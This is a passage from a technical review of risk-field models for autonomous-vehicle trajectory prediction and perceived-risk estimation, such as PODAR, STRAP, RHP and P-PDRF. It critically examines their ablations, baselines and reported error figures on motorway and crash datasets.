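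That describes the experiment efficiently, but the obstacles never moved, so the fit cannot show whether PODAR handles relative motion correctly. The distance constant is also a poor guide to following, because it was fitted to sideways gaps. The drivers' weights fell below 40 per cent at 1 metre and below 20 per cent at 2 metres, which corresponds to B of about 0.9 per metre. If B has the same value lengthwise, the risk for a car following 8 metres behind another at the same speed is less than 0.1 per cent of the damage. The original PODAR formula, which uses a gentler curve than the exponential, gives 24 per cent. Yang and colleagues do not report which constants they used.

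### From four directions to five levels

Yang and colleagues call PODAR a risk field, although it gives one number per road user and no value for empty points on the road. They compute that number for each road user within range, divide the surroundings into front, rear, left and right regions, and keep only the highest number in each region.

Two more inputs, weighted counts of vehicles and of pedestrians, restore some of the information that the maxima discard. Each road user counts as 1 in front of the ego vehicle, 0.6 at the side and 0.3 behind. Six numbers per frame thus represent the surroundings. A car that overtakes the ego vehicle appears first in the rear value, then in a side value and finally in the front value, but the data don't identify it as the same car.

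The second data stream contains the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration, position and orientation. Earlier models joined the two streams into one list. Yang and colleagues process the sequences with an LSTM and then link the streams by cross-attention, with one stream supplying the queries and the other the keys and values. The network can then learn, for example, to give a high front value more weight when the ego vehicle is accelerating. It outputs one of five risk levels, from 0 (no risk) to 4 (highest).

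To get the ratings for training, Yang and colleagues showed volunteers 1,460 seconds of video from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. Three screens imitated the view from a car, with a small rear-view picture at the top. The video included overtaking, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. The volunteers rated the risk as they watched by pressing keys from 0 to 4. Their ratings may differ from the danger they would feel in a moving car. The 42 participants, 26 men and 16 women, had held a licence or driven for 2.1 years on average, and none for more than six. The study used 40 valid sets of ratings.

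Yang and colleagues compared their network with six others by the area under the curve (AUC). For a single risk level, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame at that level gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen frame at a different level. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yang and colleagues used five levels, so they had to combine several such values, but they do not say how.

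| Classifier | AUC, all drivers together | AUC, average of four driver groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.591 | 0.635 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.604 | 0.651 |
| Support vector machine | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| Fully connected neural network | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.809 | 0.863 |
| LSTM with cross-attention | 0.895 | 0.949 |

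The last column comes from a second step, in which a clustering algorithm sorted the drivers into four groups by gender, age, experience and driving style, and Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each group. The idea is plausible, since Chen and colleagues had found large differences between drivers. In the spoken responses, two drivers' weights for the same future moment could differ by nearly 60 percentage points.

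Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in AUC from 0.895 to 0.949 to the drivers' traits, but their comparison lacks a control. Any smaller group contains somewhat less disagreement about each frame, so even a random division might raise the AUC a little. Testing four random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the traits.

The final networks were about equally accurate at all five levels. They still missed 23 per cent of the frames that volunteers had rated most dangerous, which would matter in a warning system.

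### Which features went with higher ratings

Before training, Yang and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on eight features. For each feature, this method calculates F, the ratio of the variation in ratings associated with the feature to the variation that remains unexplained. F is large when the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Feature | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Front risk | 12.7 | 0.001 |
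| Acceleration | 8.4 | 0.005 |
| Right risk | 6.6 | 0.011 |
| Left risk | 6.1 | 0.015 |
| Number of vehicles | 2.9 | 0.091 |
| Speed | 2.9 | 0.092 |
| Rear risk | 2.8 | 0.094 |
| Number of pedestrians | 2.4 | 0.125 |

(Yang and colleagues print 6.604 for left risk, but only a value near 6.06 fits their sum of squares and p-value.)

Only the first four of the eight features are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, though Yang and colleagues treat all eight as significant. The F and p values correspond to roughly 125 observations, far fewer than the 14,600 frames in the video, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they selected those observations.

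The order of the directions makes sense because drivers mostly look ahead, but it may partly reflect the set-up, since the rear view was a small inset on the centre screen. Yang and colleagues infer that gentler acceleration might lower perceived risk more than a lower speed would. Their data can't separate the effect of acceleration from the effect of whatever caused it. Cars brake hard when something happens in front of them, and the volunteers could see the event but not feel the braking, so they may have rated the event rather than the braking.

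### The same inputs and the same video

All seven networks received the same features, including the four PODAR maxima, so the rise from 0.809 to 0.895 comes from cross-attention and whatever extra capacity came with it. The reported 10 per cent improvement over the state of the art also compares networks with the same inputs, the grouped network at 0.949 and a grouped LSTM at 0.863. Neither comparison measures what PODAR contributes. Yang and colleagues could have tested that by replacing each maximum with the distance and closing speed of the nearest road user in that region and training the same network again. The analysis of variance doesn't isolate PODAR's contribution either, because plain distances might be just as closely related to the ratings.

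The AUC values depend on how the researchers split the frames into training and test sets, which they do not state. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a volunteer's rating rarely changes between them. If the researchers assigned frames at random, with 80 per cent for training, 96 per cent of the test frames would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A network could then score well by recognising the moment in the video, without having learned anything general about risk. It might identify that moment from the ego vehicle's position, which is one of its inputs.

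Splitting the data by person would not solve this problem, because all the volunteers rated the same video and every scene would still appear in both sets. A better test would use whole stretches of video that were left out of training, preferably rated by people whose ratings were also left out. Without such a test, 0.949 measures how well the network reproduces ratings of this video and could greatly overstate its accuracy on another road.

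### Past risk as an input to trajectory prediction

A vehicle's recorded later path is a firmer target for prediction than a rating. Han and colleagues trained and tested their LSTM on complicated traffic in the Chinese cities of Xiongan and Wuhan. Over six seconds, removing the nine risk values raised the ADE from 1.12 to 1.21 metres and the FDE from 2.63 to 2.76 metres. Over two and four seconds, it raised both errors by 3 to 8 per cent.

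Apart from the risk values, the LSTM receives only the vehicle's own past positions, so the ablated version has no information about other road users. The ablation therefore shows that information about the neighbours helps, but their positions and speeds might have helped just as much. In the complete system, this LSTM predicts only objects that are outside the lanes and have a long enough history. For the others, the system uses the map and a simple motion model.

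*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test, because the model it extends already receives the past motion of every neighbour. That model, the Motion Transformer (MTR), predicts a path to each of a set of likely endpoints. Because ordinary datasets contain few dangerous situations, Wang, Xu and colleagues created their own in a driving simulator, where background cars braked suddenly or cut in while 11 volunteers drove. The 22.5 hours of driving produced 1,879 usable events, and the volunteer crashed in 38 per cent of them.

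Their risk value is a version of the Driver's Risk Field multiplied by the cost of a collision. This cost includes the other vehicle's kinetic energy and relative speed, whereas Kolekar and colleagues' model uses fixed costs. For each neighbour and each past moment, the predictor receives the field value, the cost and their product. A separate encoder processes this history, and attention then combines it with the motion and map data. Because each neighbour has its own risk history, this method loses less information than Yang and colleagues' four maxima.

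Wang and colleagues added two more components. One makes the network produce paths at several preset levels of risk, and the other trains it to predict future risk as well as the path. The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres for the best of six paths.

| Test events | MTR | With risk history | With all three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.888 / 2.167 | 0.843 / 2.033 | 0.760 / 1.849 |
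| Collision in 1 s | 0.123 / 0.223 | 0.121 / 0.250 | 0.110 / 0.210 |
| Collision in 2 s | 0.593 / 1.471 | 0.542 / 1.523 | 0.485 / 1.237 |
| Collision in 5 s | 1.940 / 5.186 | 1.990 / 5.012 | 1.891 / 4.656 |

Risk history alone lowered five of the eight errors; the three it raised were all in events that ended in a collision. The share of collisions that none of the six paths predicted rose from 10.3 to 11.3 per cent. The benefit was clearest in events without a collision, where both errors fell by 5 to 6 per cent. With all three components, all eight errors were lower than MTR's. Wang and colleagues added the components one after another, so the table can't show whether the other two would have worked as well without the risk history.

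These differences may also be partly noise. The published miss rates are consistent with only 40 to 50 test events in each collision group, so one or two unusual crashes could change an average noticeably. Reducing the number of preset risk levels from four to three lowered the average error for collisions in 5 seconds by 7 per cent, a larger change than the risk history made. For collisions in 1 second, assuming that the vehicle keeps its speed and course gave an ADE of 0.124 metres, practically the same as MTR's. More information hardly helps a predictor in the last second because so little can change in that time.

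Other researchers have used risk fields as inputs. *SA-LSTM* (2023), which *A Survey on Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Procedures for Intelligent Driving* describes as an off-road model, uses one to select information about the surroundings before an LSTM predicts the paths of several moving agents. *STRAP*, by Ning and colleagues, attaches past subjective and objective risk values to the vehicle states. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whom Ning and colleagues cite in *From Cues to Horizons*, added safety field theory to a model of interactions between vehicles and vulnerable road users. The choice of formula probably matters more for these interactions than on a motorway, because using the vehicle formula for pedestrians caused the largest loss of accuracy in Link and colleagues' tests.

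Ning and colleagues object that past risk leaves out how danger develops along the different paths a vehicle might take. In the motorway cut-in, the ego driver can brake or move to another lane. The preceding three seconds of risk history are the same for both choices, even if a car in the other lane makes one of them far more dangerous. A history of PODAR values includes some information about the future, because each value contains a three-second forecast. But that forecast assumes a single path for each road user, so it doesn't give a separate risk for each of the driver's options.

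## Using the field inside a trajectory predictor

A predictor can avoid this limitation by computing risk for the places a vehicle might go. A research group at New York University has built two such predictors around the composite field, which Zuo and colleagues developed in the same group. STRAP (July 2025) computes the risk at 100 possible destinations for the target vehicle. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) presents RHP (risk horizon profiling), which computes the risk at five moments along each of 100 typical paths and learns how much weight to give each moment.

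### Choosing neighbours by risk

STRAP uses three seconds of recorded motion to forecast the next five. To choose which surrounding vehicles to include, Ning and colleagues first compute the composite field between the target and every other vehicle in the scene, then keep those whose subjective or objective value is above 0.005. Choosing the nearest vehicles would be simpler but could include a harmless car in the next lane. On average, six vehicles exceed this threshold, and the model accepts at most 15.

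This rule's range depends on the field's scales, which Ning and colleagues do not report for STRAP. With the illustrative settings used earlier for the composite field (10 metres lengthwise, 3 seconds to the closest approach and exponents of 2), a car directly ahead moving at the target's speed satisfies the rule only within 23 metres. If the target is closing on the car at 10 m/s, the car satisfies the rule at up to 69 metres.

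The rule can therefore include a distant car on a collision course, but it can also leave out a nearby car that matters. If the target and a car 30 metres ahead are both travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is one second, and the target's driver would have to react if the car ahead braked. But that car's objective value is zero and its subjective value is about 0.0001, so STRAP would leave it out with these settings. Ning and colleagues did not test a version of STRAP that picks the nearest vehicles, so their results don't show whether choosing by risk improves the forecasts.

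For every vehicle it keeps, STRAP receives the past positions, velocities and accelerations, along with the vehicle's size, type and lane. It also receives the past subjective and objective risk, much like the models in the previous section. An LSTM processes each vehicle's history. Attention then compares the vehicles at each past moment, and a second attention step compares the moments for each vehicle. After three rounds, the network has 64 numbers for each vehicle at each past moment.

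### Scoring 100 destinations

A clustering algorithm sorts the positions that vehicles in the recordings reached after five seconds into 100 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a destination with a position and a velocity. A small network predicts each neighbour's position and speed after five seconds. STRAP then computes the composite field as if the target were at each destination in turn.

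The motorway cut-in provides an example of these scores. The target is the ego vehicle, travelling at 30 m/s. The third car has just moved in front of it at 27 m/s, with 17 metres between their centres. If the third car keeps its speed, it will be 152 metres ahead of the target's present position after five seconds. The table gives the risk from this car alone at three possible destinations, again using the illustrative settings and treating the cars as points.

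| Destination after 5 s | Position relative to the third car | Subjective value | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane, still at 30 m/s | 2 m behind its centre | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Same lane, after braking to 25 m/s | 14.5 m behind | 0.12 | 0 |
| Next lane, still at 30 m/s | 2 m behind and 3.5 m to the side | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first destination is almost at the other car's position, so the target is unlikely to end up there. The field gives the network this information directly, so the network doesn't need to infer it from positions. STRAP adds up the values from all neighbours, so its totals can exceed 1, unlike the combined values in Zuo and colleagues' model.

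Each destination now has six numbers, two each for position, velocity and risk. The network expands them into a query, and the keys and values come from the target's encoded history, so cross-attention selects the parts of the history relevant to each destination. For the destination in the next lane, for example, the network can give more weight to a moment when the target began to drift sideways. After two rounds of cross-attention, an LSTM turns the result into a probability distribution for the target's position at each future moment.

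NYU's project page, *Risk-informed vehicle trajectory prediction for autonomous driving*, describes the resulting predictions as interpretable. An engineer can inspect the 100 pairs of risk values and spot an implausible one. But the values pass through several more layers before they affect the forecast, and Ning and colleagues did not test whether raising the risk at a destination makes STRAP predict that destination less often.

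STRAP computes future risk only at the end of the five seconds. A path that passes within centimetres of a lorry after two seconds and ends in an empty lane therefore gets almost the same scores as a safe path to the same place.

### Giving dangerous scenes more weight in training

Most motorway driving is uneventful, so a network that minimises its average error learns mainly from uneventful scenes. Ning and colleagues counter this by multiplying the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by a factor that depends on risk:

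$$\gamma_{risk}=\max\left[e^{R_s+R_o}-\beta,\;1\right],\qquad L=\gamma_{risk}\left(L_{goal}+L_{traj}\right)$$

R_s and R_o are the subjective and objective risk of the target vehicle. L_goal is the squared error of the neighbours' predicted destinations. L_traj combines the squared error of the target's predicted path with a penalty for giving a low probability to the positions the target reached. The constant β sets the risk above which the factor exceeds 1.

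Ning and colleagues do not give their value of β, so these examples assume that it is 1. If the subjective risk is 0.5 and the objective risk is 0.7, the factor is e^1.2 − 1, or 2.32, and an error in this scene counts more than twice as much as the same error on an empty road. The factor stays at 1 until the total risk reaches 0.69, then grows quickly with no upper limit. In a traffic jam with several close neighbours and a total risk of 2.5, the factor is 11.2, even if all the vehicles are moving slowly and safely.

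### How much STRAP gains

The table gives RMSE averaged over forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds ahead. STDAN, an attention-based predictor that also models drivers' intentions, was the most accurate of the four baselines.

| Model | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.15 m | 1.75 m |
| STDAN | 1.87 m | 0.48 m |
| STRAP, ordinary loss | 1.78 m | 0.33 m |
| STRAP, risk-weighted loss | 1.78 m | 0.33 m |
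| STRAP without risk fusion | 1.84 m | Not tested |
| STRAP without attention across time | 1.85 m | Not tested |
| STRAP without attention across vehicles | 2.04 m | Not tested |

STRAP's prediction error is 4.8 per cent lower than STDAN's on NGSIM and 31.2 per cent lower on highD. The absolute differences are closer, at 0.09 and 0.15 metres, because errors on highD are smaller overall.

When Ning and colleagues remove the fusion module, which scores the destinations and uses them as queries, the model loses about two thirds of its lead on NGSIM. This is the paper's best evidence for the field, but it does not isolate the field's effect. The module also supplies the 100 destinations, which could help a predictor even without risk values. On the other hand, the reduced model still had the risk-weighted loss and, as far as the description shows, the past risk values and the risk-based choice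 of neighbours. A better control would have kept the same 100 destinations but left out the two risk numbers.

The fusion module lowered the error by 7 centimetres at one, two and three seconds, but by only 4 centimetres at four and five seconds. A module that scores positions five seconds ahead might be expected to help most at five seconds. Removing either attention step also raised the one-second error by 8 to 10 centimetres, so the short-term gain may come more from the size of the network than from risk.

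The weighted loss left the overall average unchanged, but its effect appears when Ning and colleagues group the NGSIM scenes by time to collision. These collisions must be projected, because the recordings show ordinary traffic.

| Group | STDAN | STRAP, ordinary loss | STRAP, risk-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in 1 s | 4.11 m | 3.61 m | 3.53 m |
| Collision in 2 s | 3.50 m | 3.24 m | 3.14 m |
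| Collision in 3 s | 2.81 m | 2.67 m | 2.63 m |
| Collision in 5 s | 2.22 m | 2.18 m | 2.16 m |
| No collision | 2.01 m | 1.87 m | 1.87 m |

*Beyond RMSE* (2022) argues that averages of this kind can hide important patterns when rare events matter. The effect of the weighted loss is a small example. The weighting lowered the error by 2 to 3 per cent in the two most urgent groups without raising it in harmless scenes. But STRAP had most of its advantage over STDAN in urgent scenes even without the weighting. In the most urgent group, the architecture accounts for 50 centimetres of the improvement and the weighting for 8.

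The grouped results need caution because STRAP's RMSE is at least 1.87 metres in every group, while its overall average is 1.78 metres. An overall RMSE can't be lower than the RMSE of every group in it, so the two tables must use different samples or different ways of averaging.

The NGSIM recordings are another concern. *Multi-Head Attention based Probabilistic Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2020) points out that the raw data contain errors such as false collisions, and therefore uses highD instead. If a tracking error places two cars in the same spot, the field reaches its highest value there, so the weighted loss gives the most weight to erroneous data. Ning and colleagues do not say whether they corrected these errors.

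### RHP: risk along the whole path

RHP addresses this limitation of STRAP by computing risk one, two, three, four and five seconds ahead. Like STRAP, it first encodes three seconds of past motion. From this encoding, it coarsely forecasts each vehicle's position and velocity at those five times. Training compares these forecasts with the recordings, which gives the network an extra training signal for predicting motion, even before it uses the field.

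The model also has 100 typical paths that the target might follow. For each path, it computes the composite field after one second and at four later moments, using the target's position on the path and the neighbours' positions from the coarse forecast. In the lorry example, the risk at two seconds would now be high even though the destination is safe. The model could still miss a very brief encounter between two of the five moments, although the objective field at the earlier moment may reflect it.

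The field's parameters are trainable in RHP, whereas Zuo and colleagues had set them from drivers' spacing. Training can adjust them because the formulas are smooth. For a car directly ahead, the subjective value changes with its lengthwise scale at the rate

$$\frac{\partial r_s}{\partial\gamma_x}=r_s\,\frac{\beta_x}{\gamma_x}\left(\frac{\Delta x}{\gamma_x}\right)^{\beta_x}$$

When the distance and the scale are both 10 metres and the exponent is 2, r_s is 0.37 and rises at a rate of 0.074 per metre of scale. Lengthening the scale to 11 metres raises r_s to about 0.44. If a higher value would have improved the forecast in this scene, training lengthens the scale slightly, and it repeats this process over millions of scenes.

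Training the parameters saves the engineer from setting the scales by hand, but it changes what the field measures, because training favours parameters that help to predict positions. If a car 40 metres ahead is useful for forecasting the target's speed, training can give it a high "risk" although it poses no danger. The names "subjective" and "objective" then describe only where the two formulas came from.

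### Learning which moments matter

Forecasts for the fifth second are much less reliable than those for the first, so giving the network five risk values for each of 100 paths could hurt its predictions as easily as improve them. RHP therefore learns a weight for each of the five moments. Attention uses the risk after one second as the query and compares it with the risks at all five moments to produce the weights.

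Suppose the risks along one path are 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the network assigns the five moments match scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. These scores give weights of 0.11, 0.11, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.30. The weighted risk is 0.28, compared with a plain average of 0.21. (The real network applies the weights to lists of numbers that encode the risks, not to the raw values.)

In the SHRP2 scenes that ended in a crash, the network gave more weight to the risk at five seconds, while in safe scenes it favoured the risk at one second. Ning and colleagues also show a near-crash in which the ego vehicle approaches a braking car. The weight moved towards the fifth second as the objective risk rose, and moved back once the ego vehicle had slowed down. The weights show which inputs were useful to the network, but not whether drivers direct their attention in the same way.

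The last stage predicts six paths at once. Each starts as a set of learned numbers that serve as queries for cross-attention, which gathers first the weighted risk information and then the target's history. In STRAP, the risk scores form the queries, while in RHP they are among the data that the queries draw on. For each path, the network outputs an overall probability and, for every future moment, a position with its uncertainty and a velocity. Training corrects the network mainly on the path closest to the real one, which leaves the other five free to cover alternatives.

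The computation is fast enough for use in a vehicle. With one encoder layer, one decoder layer and up to 30 road users, a forecast took 13 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. Ning and colleagues do not give the speed of the SHRP2 version, which has three encoder layers and two decoder layers.

### Results on highD and SHRP2

Ning and colleagues tested RHP on highD and on reconstructed SHRP2 recordings. Li and colleagues, who tested risk measures on SHRP2 reconstructions, report that these give ten positions per second over the 15 seconds before impact. The reconstructions have no lane information.

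The table compares RHP with four of its seven baselines. Each cell gives minADE, minFDE and RMSE in metres. RMSE is calculated for the path the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | highD, 5 s | SHRP2, 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| PiP | 0.70 / 1.71 / 2.27 | 1.32 / 3.17 / 5.41 |
| GNP | 0.46 / 0.98 / 3.50 | 1.20 / 1.92 / 7.49 |
| STDAN | 0.31 / 0.92 / 1.33 | 1.60 / 3.94 / 6.06 |
| HLTP | 0.30 / 0.94 / 1.32 | 1.25 / 2.91 / 4.61 |
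| RHP | 0.13 / 0.38 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 1.46 / 4.98 |

RHP had the lowest errors on highD, with a five-second RMSE 25 per cent below HLTP's. On SHRP2, its five-second minFDE was 2.36 metres, 29 per cent below the 3.33 metres of GNP, the best baseline on that measure.

RHP's results on SHRP2 are weaker when it is judged on a single path. HLTP had a lower RMSE than RHP at three seconds (2.55 metres against 2.98) and at four seconds, although Ning and colleagues write that RHP outperformed all the baselines. RHP's six paths usually include a good one, but the model does not always rank it first. A planner that prepares for all six could still benefit from RHP, but one that follows only the most probable path would have done better with HLTP at these two horizons.

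### What the field adds to RHP

The ablations are more informative than the comparison with other models because they leave the rest of the network largely unchanged. In the first set, run on SHRP2, Ning and colleagues varied the source of the future positions that RHP uses to compute risk. ADE and FDE again refer to the best of six paths.

| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| No endpoint prediction and no risk | 1.03 m | 2.51 m |
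| Risk from constant-velocity forecasts | 1.05 m | 2.56 m |
| Full model, risk from learned forecasts | 0.96 m | 2.36 m |
| Risk from true future positions | 0.91 m | 2.16 m |

Prediction errors were slightly higher with risk computed from constant-velocity forecasts than without risk. Ning and colleagues suggest that inaccurate positions produce misleading risk values. A constant-velocity forecast places a car braking at 3 m/s² nearly 38 metres too far ahead after five seconds, so the field can show an open road where a stationary car will be.

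No deployed system has the true future positions of other vehicles. Using them gives a useful upper limit on performance, but it improves more than the risk values, because the positions also reveal what the other drivers will do. If the car ahead is going to brake, its true position five seconds later is strong evidence that the target will brake too. The 5-centimetre gap in ADE between the full model and the version with true future positions is therefore not all due to errors in the risk values.

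The full model's ADE is 7 centimetres lower than that of the version without risk, but this difference includes the benefit of extra training in predicting endpoints. Isolating the effect of risk requires comparing the full model with a version that predicts endpoints but does not compute risk. Ning and colleagues report results for this version in a second set of ablations, which groups scenes by projected danger. In the "no collision" scenes, no collision is projected within ten seconds. Each cell gives ADE and FDE in metres.

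| Version | SHRP2, collision in 5 s | SHRP2, no collision | highD, collision in 5 s | highD, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither endpoints nor risk | 1.18 / 2.67 | 1.00 / 2.45 | 0.28 / 0.89 | 0.15 / 0.44 |
| Endpoints only | 1.15 / 2.57 | 0.98 / 2.40 | 0.30 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.45 |
| Endpoints, risk at 5 s only | 1.15 / 2.56 | 0.98 / 2.41 | 0.22 / 0.62 | 0.15 / 0.46 |
| Endpoints, all five risks, no weighting | 1.17 / 2.61 | 1.00 / 2.44 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.37 |
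| Full model | 1.13 / 2.51 | 0.96 / 2.36 | 0.22 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.37 |

On SHRP2, the field and its weighting lowered ADE by 2 centimetres in both dangerous and harmless scenes, and FDE by 6 centimetres in dangerous scenes and 4 in harmless ones, or about 2 per cent. Predicting the endpoints without any risk values reduced the errors by about as much.

A gain of this size may be due to chance. Both sets of ablations include a version with neither endpoint prediction nor risk. Its ADE and FDE are 1.03 and 2.51 metres in the first set, and about 1.01 and 2.46 metres in the second, based on a weighted average of its groups. Two versions with the same description therefore differ by 2 centimetres in ADE and 5 in FDE, which is roughly the same as the improvement from adding the field. Ning and colleagues report one figure for each version and do not give the spread over repeated training runs.

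The gains on highD are larger. In scenes with a collision due within five seconds, the full model's ADE was 0.22 metres, 27 per cent lower than the 0.30 for endpoints only, and its FDE was 0.62 metres, 23 per cent lower than the 0.80 for endpoints only. In harmless scenes, the field lowered ADE by 2 centimetres and FDE by 8.

The dangerous group makes up only 0.16 per cent of the highD data. Ning and colleagues cut the recordings into about 17 million overlapping windows, so the group would contain roughly 27,000 windows if that share holds for the whole dataset. However, highD follows only 110,000 vehicles, which makes about 155 windows per vehicle on average. One close approach can therefore fill dozens of nearly identical windows, and a few unusual drivers could noticeably affect the result.

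On highD, the comparison with the endpoint-only version also slightly overstates the field's benefit. In scenes with a collision due within ten seconds, the model with neither endpoint prediction nor risk had an ADE of 0.21 metres. Adding endpoint prediction alone raised this to 0.26, while adding both lowered it to 0.18. The full model's error is therefore 8 centimetres lower than the endpoint-only version's, but only 3 centimetres lower than that of the model with neither.

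On SHRP2, the weighting of the moments seems to matter more than the risk values themselves. Using all five risks without weighting gave slightly higher errors than using endpoints only, while adding the weighting brought the errors slightly below the endpoints-only level. The choice of query made little difference, since queries based on the three-second risk, the average risk or a set of learned numbers mostly gave errors within a few centimetres of the full model's.

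But the weighting module also enlarges the network, and Ning and colleagues did not test it with plain distances and closing speeds in place of the field. Their ablations therefore support the narrower conclusion that a predictor can benefit from information about where a vehicle's neighbours will be relative to each of its possible paths.

### Why the headline comparisons show less

Comparing whole models can't isolate the effect of the risk field, because the models differ in many other ways. STRAP receives accelerations, vehicle types and lanes, while the older LSTM baselines mainly use past positions. A car that brakes steadily at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds ends up 1 metre behind where it would have been at constant velocity. A network that receives the acceleration can account for most of this difference without any risk field.

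Some of the baselines also contain fields. *Goal-based Neural Physics Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Model* (Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GNP, which predicts a goal for each vehicle and then computes an attraction towards the goal and a repulsion from neighbours and lane lines. The repulsion comes from a potential field whose strength a network sets at each moment. Removing it raised the five-second ADE on highD from 0.59 to 0.87 metres. RHP's lead over GNP is therefore a lead over another model with a field. Ning and colleagues also had to switch off the parts of GNP that use lanes, because SHRP2 has no lane data, and they note that this may have worsened GNP's results.

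PiP raises a different fairness problem because its planning module uses the true future path of one vehicle to predict its neighbours' paths. *Maneuver-based Trajectory Prediction for Self-driving Cars Using Spatio-temporal Convolutional Networks* (2021) points this out and therefore uses a version of PiP without the module. Ning and colleagues do not say which version they trained.

How researchers run a baseline can affect its reported error more than adding the field does. In the ablations, the field improves the error by only a few centimetres, but STDAN's five-second RMSE on highD differs by up to 1.5 metres between papers. It is 1.22 metres in the STRAP paper, 1.33 in the RHP paper, 1.66 in *Less is More* (2024) and 2.76 in Gan and colleagues' paper. Gan and colleagues may have copied the wrong column, because their first two values for STDAN match those that *AI2-Active Safety* (2025)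 lists for another predictor, GRIP.

Even the error of a baseline that needs no training varies between papers. Assuming constant velocity gives a five-second RMSE on NGSIM of 6.25 metres in the STRAP paper and 4.90 metres in *AI2-Active Safety*. The difference can only come from the choice of scenes, the estimate of the current velocity or the definition of the error. *AI2-Active Safety* defines RMSE as an average over all moments up to the horizon, including the first seconds, which are easier to predict, while many tables give the error at the horizon alone.

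Gan and colleagues use a similar definition and report a five-second RMSE of 0.50 metres for GNP on highD, whereas Ning and colleagues obtained 3.50 metres when they retrained GNP. The 0.50 figure can't be right under that definition, because the ADE for the same forecasts is 0.59 metres and an RMSE can't be smaller than the average of the same errors.

STDAN and HLTP were also not the strongest possible baselines. HLTP++, the model in *Less is More*, has a five-second RMSE of 0.75 metres on highD, lower than the published figures for STRAP and RHP. On NGSIM, its average RMSE of 1.63 metres is also lower than STRAP's 1.78. Another predictor with a risk-guided attention mechanism, in *Special Topic on Digital-Intelligent Transportation*, reached 0.85 metres on highD. None of these figures proves that one model is better than another, because reported results for the same baseline vary so much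 between papers.

A model that outperforms another on motorway data may not do so in other traffic. STDAN was far more accurate than constant velocity on both NGSIM and highD, but in the emergency-vehicle scenes that make up *SIREN-Bench* (2026), its average five-second RMSE was 13.10 metres, compared with 5.56 metres for constant velocity.

For the same reasons, the STRAP and RHP tables can't be compared directly. The STRAP paper reports RMSE for a single forecast on NGSIM and highD, while most of the RHP results, including all the ablations, are errors of the best of six paths on highD and SHRP2. The baseline figures also differ. STRAP's table repeats older published figures for at least one baseline, Social-LSTM. Its five-second RMSE on highD is 3.41 metres both there and in *Less is More*, but Ning and colleagues retrained it for the RHP paper and got 2.86 metres.

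STRAP, the older model, has a lower RMSE at five seconds on highD than RHP (0.91 metres against 0.99), and RMSE on highD is the only measure that both papers report. Ning and colleagues did not include STRAP among RHP's baselines. The closest substitute is an ablated version of RHP that, like STRAP, computes risk at only one moment, five seconds ahead. In the most urgent highD scenes, this version was exactly as accurate as the full model. The full model's FDE was 9 centimetres lower in harmless highD scenes and 5 centimetres lower in both groups of scenes on SHRP2. The four additional moments therefore helped a little, but not in the scenes where the field made the most difference.

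## Building the field from predictions, and training networks to produce it

STRAP and RHP use a risk field to improve a forecast. A forecast can also be used to build the field: a network predicts several possible paths for each vehicle, and a formula turns those paths into a field. Researchers have also trained networks to output risk values directly, using a hand-designed field to label the training data.

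### Weighting each manoeuvre by its probability

PDRF gives every neighbouring car the same spread of possible accelerations, whether or not its driver is about to change lanes. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, replaced this fixed spread with a learned forecast. Their measure, P-PDRF, considers three manoeuvres (staying in lane, moving left and moving right):

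$$\text{P-PDRF}=\max_{\Delta t}\sum_{i=1}^{3}m_i\,c_i\,s_i$$

Here m_i is the probability of manoeuvre i, c_i is the probability of a collision if the driver carries it out, and s_i is the crash energy, calculated as in PDRF but with the predicted velocities. The model computes the sum at 0.2-second intervals over the next three seconds and keeps the highest value. This catches collisions that PDRF can miss because it checks only a single moment.

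Two LSTM networks supply the inputs. The first receives two seconds of past positions for the car and its neighbours, the car's position within its lane, and whether there is a lane on either side. It outputs the three manoeuvre probabilities. For each manoeuvre, the second network predicts the car's position at every future moment as a two-dimensional normal distribution. The collision probability is the share of that distribution in which the two vehicles' bodies would overlap.

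This makes the result very sensitive to the predicted spread. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are level with each other in lanes 3.5 metres apart. They touch if one is at least 1.7 metres closer to the other than predicted. The probability of this is 0.03 per cent if the sideways standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and 4.5 per cent if it is 1 metre.

Wang and colleagues simulated 400 cut-ins at different speeds, of which 85 ended in a crash. P-PDRF with a threshold of 100 joules and PDRF with a threshold of 50 joules classified every case correctly, while TTC with a threshold of 3 seconds missed 48 crashes. On average, P-PDRF passed its threshold 3.43 seconds before the crash, compared with 2.49 for PDRF and 1.31 for TTC. They chose the thresholds on the same cases. The neighbouring car also changed lanes in all 400, so a network that predicted lane changes too readily would have given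 earlier warnings without causing any false alarms.

How they trained the network encourages that bias. Drivers stay in lane in about 97.5 per cent of highD samples, and a network trained on the data in these proportions missed many lane changes. They therefore trained on equal numbers of the three manoeuvres, knowingly accepting more false predictions of lane changes. A network trained this way overstates how likely lane changes are in ordinary traffic. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30 per cent to a left lane change and 70 per cent to staying in lane, and these probabilities are correct for the balanced data. If left lane changes make up 1.25 per cent of real samples, the real probability is only about 0.5 per cent. Because of this overstatement, P-PDRF is no longer the average crash energy to expect, although it is still measured in joules.

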